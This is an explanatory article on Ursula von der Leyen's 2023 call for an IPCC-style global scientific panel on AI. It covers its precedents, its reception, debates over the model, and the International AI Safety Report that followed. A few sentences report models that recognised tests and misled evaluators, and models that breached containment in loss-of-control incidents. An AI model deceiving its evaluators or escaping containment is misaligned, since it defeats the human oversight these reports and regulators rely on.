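# Ursula von der Leyen's 2023 call for a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC

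## What von der Leyen proposed in September 2023

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, proposed a global panel on artificial intelligence (AI) that would assess the technology's risks and benefits for governments. She modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose scientists assess published climate research. She devoted four sentences to the panel in a speech to the European Parliament in Strasbourg that mostly covered other subjects, including wind power, Chinese electric cars, migration and the war in Ukraine.

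The Commission is the executive of the European Union and drafts EU laws, which the Parliament and the member states' ministers then amend and adopt. Von der Leyen, a former German defence minister, had led it since 2019. Each September the Commission's President gives a State of the Union address to the Parliament, reviewing the past year and setting out plans for the next. The European Information Hub (2023) dates this custom to 2010. The 2023 address was the last of von der Leyen's first term and came about nine months before European elections. Some of the promises in such a speech are bills the Commission can propose by itself, but others, such as a global panel, depend on governments outside the EU.

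### How the IPCC works

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. Its member governments commission each assessment, agree on an outline and nominate experts to write it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how the appointed scientists then divide into working groups by theme, such as the physical science, the impacts of warming and the means of limiting it. They read the peer-reviewed literature and judge what it establishes and how firmly, but run no new experiments. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023), 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

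Few ministers will read a report of that size, so each report opens with a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from 195 member states must approve the summary line by line. They can press for different wording or emphasis, but any amendment must be consistent with the full scientific report, a rule that Ho and colleagues count as the IPCC's particular innovation. The IPCC also tries to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", which means that it may tell governments what a given amount of warming would do but leaves them to decide how much to accept.

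Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole cycle takes five to seven years, and it requires a good deal of money and expertise from the participating states. In return, governments get a common text. A delegation that has agreed to each line of a summary will find it awkward to dispute those lines in later negotiations, and Pouget and colleagues credit this political buy-in with helping IPCC findings pass easily into national and international policy.

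### Earlier plans for an "IPCC" for AI

Other leaders had called for a similar body for AI before von der Leyen did. In June 2018 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, signed a joint statement calling for an "international study group" of experts from government, industry and civil society, according to the press release reproduced in *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* by Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Macron likened the plan to the IPCC that November, when he told a UN forum on internet governance in Paris that he would use France's coming presidency of the G7, the group of seven large Western-aligned economies, to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence" (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*).

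Macron wanted the panel to have a large scope and to include leading scientists, civil society and "all the innovators here today". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, would support it on questions of innovation, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, would support it on questions of ethics. He thought an AI panel that did not address ethics would not be a genuine "IPCC".

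In December 2018 Canada and France announced a mandate for what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The name echoed the IPCC's, but the plan had already begun to depart from that model. In the mandate published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel's mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", whereas the IPCC does not exist to promote the adoption of anything. The panel would also write reports at the request of its members.

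WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reports that by January 2020 the project had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI and had the support of every G7 country except the United States, which feared that the group would slow AI development with rigid standards. The United States dropped its opposition in May 2020, by then more worried about China's influence over the technology, and the Partnership started work the next month with fifteen founding members, including the EU. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* describes a secretariat at the OECD, centres of expertise in Montréal and Paris, and up to C$15 million from Canada over five years. Ministers sat on the Partnership's council, while its experts were to run research and pilot projects and draw up guidelines on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The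 experts' work did not include a periodic review of the world's research for governments to approve. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #128* (2023), a digital policy newsletter published five days after von der Leyen's speech, concluded that the Partnership had "sidelined" the idea of a true IPCC for AI and that alarm over generative AI had revived it.

That alarm followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and it prompted proposals for international AI bodies modelled on existing ones. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported them. Others soon proposed bodies like the IPCC or the International Civil Aviation Organization (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). These bodies would have very different powers. One like the atomic agency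 would inspect AI developers, one like the aviation organization would set standards for them, and one like the IPCC would only publish reports.

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, gave the fullest version of the IPCC-style option that summer. Their July 2023 paper set out four possible institutions. The first was a "Commission on Frontier AI", which would bring experts together to develop a shared scientific position on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Ho and colleagues gave two main reasons for it. Experts disagreed widely, even about whether AI could cause human extinction, and the disagreement might grow as the stakes rose. Some dangers might also call for international action before anyone had seen them happen, which is hard to organise when governments have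 no shared understanding of where the technology is going.

Ho and colleagues judged the aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach a scientific consensus. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests could influence the work, because AI had no discipline as robust as climate science to protect it. They thought that lighter, less official panels might keep up better with the technology. Nothing in von der Leyen's speech shows that she or her staff had read the paper. Ho and colleagues cited several recent proposals of the same kind, and by September the idea was widely known.

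### From New Delhi to Strasbourg

Von der Leyen first presented her own version of the idea three days before the Strasbourg speech, on 10 September, at the New Delhi summit of the G20, whose members include China, India, Brazil and Russia as well as the G7 countries. *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (von der Leyen, 2023) called for a new global framework for AI risks, which Europe and its partners should develop. She added that, at the global level, "we eventually need to reach the broader community of the United Nations". She then asked for a body similar to the IPCC, with "additional outreach" to scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators, who would supply knowledge about AI's risks and possible benefits.

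In Strasbourg, von der Leyen no longer mentioned the United Nations in her passage on AI. The coordinated response that the panel was meant to make possible would now build on "the work done by the Hiroshima Process and others". The Hiroshima Process was a set of talks on AI that the G7 countries and the EU had begun earlier in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. Digital Watch reported that month that guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers were still being prepared, and that ministers would probably meet in November or December to approve draft rules.

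The two statements are compatible. The word "eventually" already implied that the UN would come last, and a panel could begin among the G7 and widen later. She may also have fitted the wording to her audience, since a G7 process would have been an odd thing to recommend to a group that included China and Brazil. But the starting point matters for a body meant to represent world science. A panel that grew out of the Hiroshima Process would have begun without China or most developing countries, and the IPCC's authority rests largely on including nearly every government. Von der Leyen did not say in either statement when or how membership would widen.

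### The AI passage of the speech

von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, came to AI after a few lines on the EU's existing digital laws. She began with what the technology could do for healthcare, productivity and the climate. Then she turned to "very real threats", and read out a warning that hundreds of AI developers, academics and other experts had signed: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of that sentence puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

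The warning was the whole text of a statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no argument and no estimate of how likely extinction was, and von der Leyen added neither. She used it to show that people close to the technology were frightened of it. The news agency AFP shortened the quotation in its report that day, which The Peninsula ran as *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* (2023). The shortened version left out "extinction", the word that had made the statement famous, and made AI itself the "global priority".

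Von der Leyen argued that AI is a general technology that is accessible and adaptable to both civilian and military uses. She said it was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She therefore called for Europe and its partners to lead the way to a global framework with three pillars.

She called the first pillar guardrails, meaning binding rules. She described the AI Act, the EU's draft law on AI, as "a blueprint for the whole world" and urged the Parliament and the member states to adopt it quickly. Under the third pillar, guiding innovation, she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. She also said that the Commission would ask AI companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily before the Act took effect. She ended the passage by calling for minimum global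 standards for safe and ethical use of AI.

Von der Leyen placed the panel between these, under governance. She spoke first of a single system of governance within Europe, then of the need to join with partners in "a global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies". She described the IPCC as a global panel that provides the latest science to policymakers, and said that AI needed something similar. The panel's task was therefore to understand AI's impact, and nothing in the passage would let it write or enforce rules, which she left to the AI Act and the standards she wanted to see. Its remit, "on the risks and its benefits for humanity", was much wider than listeners might have expected from her extinction warning a minute earlier. The purpose was to let governments develop "a fast and globally coordinated response".

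In the written text of her speech, von der Leyen proposed bringing together scientists, tech companies and independent experts, "all around the table". AFP, reporting from the chamber, quoted her as saying "Yes, with scientists, but also tech companies and independent experts". One of the Commission's copies of the text carries the standard warning "Check against delivery". The spoken version sounds defensive, as if she expected someone to object to the companies.

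### How far the sketch matched the IPCC

Including companies is the clearest departure from the IPCC model. The IPCC's members are governments, and the people who write its reports do so as scientific experts; oil producers and carmakers have no separate representation. Von der Leyen went further here than in New Delhi, where she had proposed that the panel reach out to entrepreneurs and innovators. There is a practical reason to include companies. Much of the best information about the newest AI systems is proprietary, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and a panel that read only published papers would miss it. But developers would then help to judge the dangers of their own products. It would help if companies only supplied data and answered questions while other people wrote the findings, but "around the table" suggests that companies would be members.

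Another difference is that von der Leyen wanted a fast response, while the IPCC takes five years or more to complete a full assessment. She did not say how often an AI panel should report. Doubt about whether an IPCC-like process could keep pace with AI became one of the main objections to using the IPCC as a model.

Von der Leyen did not say who would appoint the AI panel's members, approve its reports, fund it or host it. In the IPCC, governments nominate experts, approve the summaries and provide funding through voluntary contributions, while the World Meteorological Organization hosts the secretariat in Geneva. The most important omission is approval, because governments accept a scientific review as their own by agreeing to its text line by line. Without that step, the panel would be an expert committee, perhaps a quicker and franker one, and would resemble the IPCC only in that both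 inform policymakers. Macron's 2018 plan had at least named the OECD and UNESCO as supporting institutions. Von der Leyen mentioned neither that plan nor the Global Partnership on AI, of which the EU was a founding member.

The speech did not set out the panel's details, and neither did the papers that the Commission issued around it. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2023* (2023), which lists the speech's main initiatives, commits the Commission to "support the creation" of a global panel to identify opportunities and risks, but not to found one itself. The President also sends a letter of intent to the Parliament and to the country that chairs the Council, the body of member-state governments, with the actions the Commission plans for the coming year. The letter of 13 September 2023, the European Commission's *Lettre d’intention État de l’Union 2023* (2023), includes the supercomputer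 scheme for start-ups among the priorities for 2024, but does not include the panel under either digital policy or Europe's role in the world. Von der Leyen explained in the letter that the Commission would propose only a limited number of new initiatives, so as to finish the laws already under negotiation, and that its work programme for 2024 would complete the list.

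## How the proposal was received, and whether the climate model suits AI

The Parliament spent the rest of the morning debating von der Leyen's speech, and no member mentioned the panel. The European Parliament's *Tuarascáil focal ar fhocal na n-imeachtaí* (2023), the verbatim record of the sitting, shows only five members touching on AI. Manfred Weber, the leader of her own centre-right group, wanted Europe's best minds working on AI and cancer research. Jordan Bardella, of the French far right, listed AI among the upheavals that Europe had to survive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, wanted the AI Act finished soon, and his Italian colleague Brando Benifei asked for courage in putting such technologies at people's service. Frances Fitzgerald, from Weber's group, welcomed plans for "leading the world in artificial intelligence". Von der Leyen did not return to the panel. She answered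 the first round of speakers on the rule of law, defence and climate policy, and in her closing remarks she mentioned AI only as something to keep "human centric".

Members talked about inflation, migration, farming and whether Romania and Bulgaria could join the Schengen border-free area, rather than the panel. A liveblog by the news site Euractiv, republished as European Business Review's *SOTEU* (2023), has only one entry on AI, about the timetable of the AI Act. Zsiros (2023), in *Mixed response from MEPs after State of the EU speech*, reported that von der Leyen's party praised the speech while other groups were sceptical of her priorities. Members' silence about the panel need not mean that they disliked it. They had nothing to vote on, because the Commission had promised only to support a panel that other governments would have to help create.

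The news agencies paid the panel more attention. AFP put it in its headline on the day of the proposal, and the Italian agency ANSA (2023) opened its report with it two days later. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, led instead with the supercomputers for start-ups, which the internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, had commented on.

In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the technology industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE, supported aligning AI governance internationally but objected to the "pessimistic portrayal of AI". She pointed to AI's uses in climate policy, cybersecurity and business. Von der Leyen had also praised AI's uses, so the objection was presumably to the extinction warning.

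Digital Watch, which had traced the idea back to Macron, called the EU's global ambitions for AI "a tad premature". The AI Act was not yet law, and Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, had just published voluntary draft guidelines. These are good reasons to doubt that other countries would copy the AI Act, but they are weaker objections to a panel, because a government can contribute to a scientific report without accepting binding rules.

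*La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, a post on an Italian mailing list, highlighted the extinction warning and quoted the passage on the panel. The speech does not seem to have been meant as a favour to tech companies, since in that passage von der Leyen also urged the Parliament to adopt binding rules for them as soon as possible. There is still some reason to ask whose interests it served, because the heads of three leading AI developers had signed the warning and she wanted tech companies on the panel.

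### Speed and evidence

These first reactions hardly addressed whether a climate body was the right model. The most obvious difficulty is that an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. One begun on the day of the speech, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, would appear between September 2028 and September 2030. Much of it would describe systems that their developers had long since replaced.

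A scientific review need not take as long as the IPCC's. Governments commissioned one on advanced AI at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Pouget and colleagues note that an interim version was ready by May 2024. It covered only the risks of general-purpose systems. Governments could comment on the text through their representatives but did not approve it. A panel can therefore keep up with AI reasonably well if it narrows its subject and limits governments' role in drafting. But von der Leyen wanted breadth and global coordination, which are much of the reason the IPCC is slow.

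Evidence is a harder problem, because the IPCC relies on peer-reviewed papers, whereas AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review. Companies also keep much of the most current data to themselves, including test results for their models and figures on how people use them. Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that, as a result, there was still very little evidence in 2025 about what people used the large general-purpose models for, even though NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions that year.

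Other assessment bodies have used evidence that was not peer reviewed. The intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, IPBES, is structured similarly to the IPCC but also uses government reports, non-profit publications and indigenous knowledge where its authors judge them relevant and credible. Pouget and colleagues add that this flexibility made the platform's work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy. The Bletchley review also used unreviewed work, and Bommasani explains that its sources were chosen for their originality, their impact and their openness about methods and limitations. This approach depends heavily on the authors' judgement, but a panel that insisted on peer review would miss much of the newest research.

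Judgement cannot replace company data that a panel is unable to see. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, either public bodies or non-profit coalitions, could collect this data, anonymise what is commercially sensitive and pass on the rest. Governments could require companies to report certain information and give them some legal protection when they do. One participant in the workshop behind the paper said that companies were interested. Companies would still have reasons to be selective about what they shared, and an intermediary without legal powers could do little to prevent this.

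### Companies as sources

Von der Leyen proposed to address the shortage of data by including companies in the panel. Her script referred to experts "all around the table", but in the chamber she said "all around the world", which suggested slightly less strongly that companies would be entitled to seats. Both versions included companies despite their conflict of interest. Developers know more than anyone else about the newest systems, but they lose money if governments conclude that those systems are dangerous. They may also gain if governments believe that the technology is advancing very fast.

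In May 2025 von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this "already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom of information request for the source of the forecast. According to The National (2025), the Commission eventually produced its sources, which included statements by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so Huang had much to gain from such a forecast.

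In November 2025, more than 70 AI scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract the remark. They accused her of promoting "AI hype" from tech companies, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They also asked her to examine marketing claims about AI products and seek impartial scientific evidence.

Their complaint about the sources was fair. A chip seller's statement is weak support for a public forecast, and an IPCC author would not cite an oil executive on sea levels. Von der Leyen herself had called for a body that would give policymakers better sources. The full Bletchley review was also available by May 2025, so having an independent report is evidently not enough to keep company claims out of a speech.

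Von der Leyen's forecast was better than the sources behind it. In July 2025, four months before the letter, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. She never defined human reasoning, and AI still fails to meet some definitions of it. But she had said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and on hard mathematical problems it had done so before the year she named.

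Company heads can be right about AI's progress even when they profit from saying so, and a panel would lose useful information by ignoring them. But it couldn't tell when they were wrong if it only repeated their claims, so companies are more useful to a panel for giving evidence than for writing its reports.

### Approval by governments

Line-by-line approval commits governments to a text, but it also lets them weaken it. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. They think this danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for instance when authors estimate how likely a future scenario is. Much of what governments want to know about AI involves similar uncertainty. AI is also more closely tied to national strategy than climate science is, so delegates would have stronger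 reasons to fight over the wording.

The UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, uses a gentler procedure. Governments can supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but not approve them. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives them some official standing. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee has only 31 member countries and avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology and safety standards. AI changes quickly, and nearly every government has an economic stake in it.

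They therefore prefer a procedure like the IPCC's for a UN body, and they value the negotiation as well as the text because the participants go on to deal with each other elsewhere. This is a good argument if the main purpose is to get governments to act together, but a weaker one if the purpose is to warn them about something they would rather not hear.

### Disagreement over extreme risks

Ho and colleagues had doubted before the speech that a broadly representative commission could reach a scientific consensus on AI. Experts disagree most about the extreme risks, including the extinction risk that von der Leyen quoted. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts on catastrophic misuse of AI, such as cyber and biological attacks, and on some ways people might lose control of AI systems.

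Other industries have long estimated the probability of disasters. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, American nuclear regulators broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them into an overall figure. The method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine may fail. Jackson and Raman's group point out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system that people use in open-ended settings. Most research on catastrophic AI risk therefore consists of scenarios without probabilities, and experts disagree about how the scenarios would unfold and what numbers to use in them. There is also no agreement on which available method is best. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

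This weakens the comparison with the IPCC, but it does not rule out a useful report. Bommasani writes that IPCC authors meet repeatedly and argue rather than vote. Where they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of likelihoods, set out the rival interpretations and record dissent. An AI panel could do most of this, but the likelihood scale would be difficult. Without an accepted way of estimating probabilities, a word such as "unlikely" would convey little more than the authors' opinion. The panel would do better to explain why experts disagree about extreme risks and what evidence might settle the matter. Jackson and colleagues also call for institutions that maintain and update risk models, a task better suited to a standing body than to one that starts a new assessment every few years.

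### The Carnegie and Oxford plan for two bodies

The fullest attempt to deal with these objections was a paper published in August 2024. It followed a July workshop on who should assess AI's risks, held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford's Martin School. Pouget and colleagues concluded in the paper that no single organisation could be fast, broad, scientifically independent and acceptable to governments all at once, so they proposed two.

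The United Nations would run the broader process. Governments would help shape its reports over a cycle of several years, much as they do at the IPCC. The reports would cover benefits and risks, and separate working groups would make them relevant to countries at every level of AI development. Pouget and colleagues admitted that a full copy of the IPCC might be too ambitious. Later bodies of the same type have had less influence, and the IPCC itself has struggled with growing politicisation.

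A separate international body would report at least once a year, and only on the risks of the most advanced AI. Independent academics from different countries would control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would have little other say, so the academics could attempt forecasts that delegates would otherwise dispute. This body would continue the work of the Bletchley review, with more countries involved, secure funding and a permanent home. Like the review, it would only summarise existing research.

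Having two reports also settles an argument about scope without either side having to give way. A single report confined to the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including China, France and many poorer states. If it covered everything, Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

Finding a home for the faster report proved awkward. Pouget and colleagues wanted a host with expertise, independence, resilience to political disputes and wide membership, and none of their three candidates had all four:

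- **The network of national AI safety institutes** had close knowledge of the technology and was small enough to avoid serious quarrels. But most countries had no such institute, and it was unclear whether China would take part.
- **The OECD** had long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but China was unlikely to be able to take part as an equal.
- **The International Science Council**, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent of the three and had wide membership, but much of its funding comes project by project.

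They advised against giving this report to the UN as well, because its secretariat lacked enough expertise and its political process might compromise the scientific one. If only one process were possible, though, they thought a scientific report under the UN would be the most workable choice. They said the British-led review should continue until a replacement was ready.

The two bodies would need some connection. Pouget and colleagues suggested a written agreement under which the UN would formally request the yearly reports and use them in its own work. The organisations could also observe each other's meetings and share advisers or staff. Neither should have to wait for the other before publishing. The UN should also go on consulting other sources, so that countries with no part in the faster report would not feel excluded.

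Compared with this plan, von der Leyen's proposal appears to give one body two jobs. Separating them is sensible, but governments would have approved only the slower report and made no commitment to the up-to-date one. If the yearly report contained an alarming finding, a government that disliked it could wait for the UN's version and then argue over the wording. Pouget and colleagues reply that a good report can have influence without formal status, but the one example they cite, the Stern Review of 2006 (a British study of the economics of climate change that the UN drew on widely), is weak support.

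### A role for the NeurIPS conference

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, proposed in 2025 to put scientists in charge and leave governments out. Bommasani argued that policymakers need researchers to produce evidence, summarise it and then work out what they agree on. The Bletchley review already summarised the evidence well, but nobody was working out what researchers agreed on. The review took more than a hundred people many months, and Bommasani thought it should not take on anything more.

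Bommasani wanted NeurIPS to try, beginning with small pilots. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, and AI researchers respect it more than any other. The international AI summits were unsuitable because they changed with the politics of the countries attending. In 2023 the American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke in Britain about the full range of AI's risks. Her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

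NeurIPS has the same problem with corporate conflicts of interest as von der Leyen's panel. Companies help fund the conference, their employees make up much of the audience, and some of its leaders have industry ties. Bommasani believes rules like those for reviewing papers can manage these conflicts. But while a reviewer with an interest in one paper can leave it to someone else, stepping aside is much harder when the question is how to regulate the whole industry. A conference of researchers also cannot commit any government to its conclusions.

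Bommasani also warns that several groups working in parallel may make general agreement harder to reach, because each may form its own consensus. The same objection applies to the two-body plan. Pouget and colleagues expected some of the same scientists to work on both reports, and hoped this would help keep the reports consistent.

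## The Bletchley summit and the International AI Safety Report

Six weeks after von der Leyen's speech, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also proposed an AI panel inspired by the IPCC. He was speaking at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, the week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he argued that governments needed a shared understanding of AI's risks before they could work together on them. He therefore wanted "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report.

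The two proposals were very similar, and both leaders quoted the same warning about extinction, though Sunak added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. He did not mention von der Leyen then or a week later, when he closed the summit with *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) and again named the IPCC as his inspiration. He was willing to acknowledge other people's work, since in that speech he credited the Hiroshima Process and the Global Partnership on AI with preparing the way for a separate agreement on testing AI models. Von der Leyen also spoke at the summit and did not claim the idea. Her proposal came first, but there is no evidence that British officials took the idea from her. They could have taken it from Macron, from Ho and colleagues or directly from the IPCC.

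### What the summit agreed

Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, attended the summit along with the EU. On 2 November they agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, on terms set out in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, to chair the report with the help of other academics. An Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating countries and other partners would advise him, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The report would cover only frontier AI, summarising existing research and identifying what needed more study, but would make no recommendations on policy or regulation.

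This was not quite what Sunak had announced. He had proposed that the nominated experts publish the report themselves, whereas under the agreement they would only advise a chair whom Britain had chosen. Sunak passed over the change in his closing speech and said that "the whole international community" had agreed to his panel. But it made the report much easier to write, because government nominees would not have to negotiate a common text. Bengio later wrote that it had been important to him that Britain gave the writers complete independence. The disadvantage was that governments had less reason to treat the findings as their own. They had also committed themselves only to a report before the next summit, and not to a permanent body.

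### Von der Leyen's four pillars

Von der Leyen had by then moved away from the IPCC model. In the prepared text of her speech that day, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she described her thinking seven weeks earlier: "At that time, I thought about something like the IPCC for climate." She explained that intense debate since then, including in the Hiroshima Process, had made it clearer what was needed. She did not explain what was wrong with the original idea or mention the new report, although the EU was supporting it.

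She now wanted a framework with four pillars. The first was a community of independent scientists with public funding and access to supercomputers to evaluate AI systems. The second was internationally accepted standards for testing AI safety. The third was a rule that every significant incident must be reported and followed up, as in aviation, where investigators publish what they learn from errors. The fourth was an international system of alerts from "trusted flaggers", which she compared to the warnings that limit the spread of computer viruses.

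Only the first pillar resembles the IPCC, though its scientists would test AI systems themselves, while IPCC authors review published research. The other three are closer to the work of a regulator or an accident investigator. They suit a technology that changes within months, since a periodic assessment is of little use when a newly released model malfunctions. But none of them would give governments a common account of the science, which was the panel's purpose. In September, von der Leyen had wanted companies on the panel, but at Bletchley she stressed that scientists must be independent and free to call out risks, and she spoke of companies mainly as responsible for their models.

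She proposed a large role in this framework for a European AI Office, which the EU's legislators were still discussing as part of the AI Act. It would oversee the most advanced models, contribute to testing standards, act on alerts and enforce the rules in all 27 member states. She also wanted it to cooperate with similar bodies abroad, including the new British and American safety institutes.

The EU built much of this for itself. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, though it had only 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission had already appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June to help it enforce the Act. The experts serve two-year terms and advise the Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI, including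 its systemic risks and how to evaluate models (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can also issue a "qualified alert", by a simple majority of its members, if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a company too, although the AI Office may refuse. These powers partly solve the problem of company secrecy, which a purely scientific panel could not do. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts contributed in autumn 2026 to the questions the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control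 incidents. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed as a result.

However, the panel works for an EU regulator, and at least 80% of its members must come from the EU and its close European partners. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's political group, complained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that member states had pressed the Commission into adopting national quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could supply a suitable expert. A global panel would face the same pressure from many more governments.

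There has been less progress internationally. By October 2026, the EU was backing a Finnish and Norwegian plan, signed by 20 more countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). This comes closer than the scientific panel to the worldwide monitoring that von der Leyen described at Bletchley, but it was still only a proposal.

### Three editions of the report

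Bengio's group took six months to produce an interim version, which came out in May 2024, just before the next summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), including advisers nominated by the EU, the UN and 30 countries, among them China and the United States. The EU's adviser was Juha Heikkilä, an official in the Commission's digital department.

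The subject was now "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This was a looser term than frontier AI. The risks covered ranged from biased decisions and copyright infringement to biological attacks and loss of control. The experts agreed that AI was already causing harm, for instance through scams and deepfakes, but disagreed on how fast it would advance and how likely the worst outcomes were. They found that no existing technique could quantitatively guarantee that an advanced system was safe.

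Members of the advisory panel could have their disagreements printed at the end of the report, but only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did so. He thought the tone was excessively negative and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education, information and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Other advisers may also have disagreed with parts of the text, but it did not bind their governments, so they had little reason to contest it.

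The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. It had 96 contributors, and the OECD joined the same 30 countries, the EU and the UN in nominating advisers. Heikkilä again represented the EU, now from the European AI Office. The report found that AI had become markedly better at programming and scientific reasoning since the interim version, and that many companies were investing in agents, which can plan and act with little human oversight. It gave more space to the environment and to the gap between countries in AI research, as Bengio had promised the year before.

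The writers still concentrated on technical remedies. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised this, pointing out that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. Seoighe had made a similar complaint, asking for regulatory approaches to be included along with technical solutions. The writers partly addressed this complaint in the next edition, which has sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient.

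Before that, they published two shorter updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October and covered new capabilities. The best models could now solve over 60% of a standard set of real software problems, up from about 40% in late 2024. In some laboratory studies, models had recognised that they were being tested and misled their evaluators. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

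More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safety testing before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such measures remained voluntary.

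This edition covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, kept labour markets, and added a section on risks to human autonomy. Bengio explained that high uncertainty about emerging risks made rigorous analysis especially valuable, and that a narrower report would complement the new UN panel, which he now co-chairs. The change brought the report closer to the more specialised of the two bodies in the Carnegie and Oxford plan, and further from what Seoighe had asked for.

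The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the American adviser for the previous editions, did not respond to a request for comment. The other 29 countries that backed the 2025 edition, including China, also backed this one, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report was still published, and Bengio has not disclosed any changes forced by the American withdrawal.

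### How the report compares with von der Leyen's panel

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes the project as inspired by the IPCC. The project is the closest thing to von der Leyen's panel that came out of the Bletchley summit, but it differs from her proposal in several ways.

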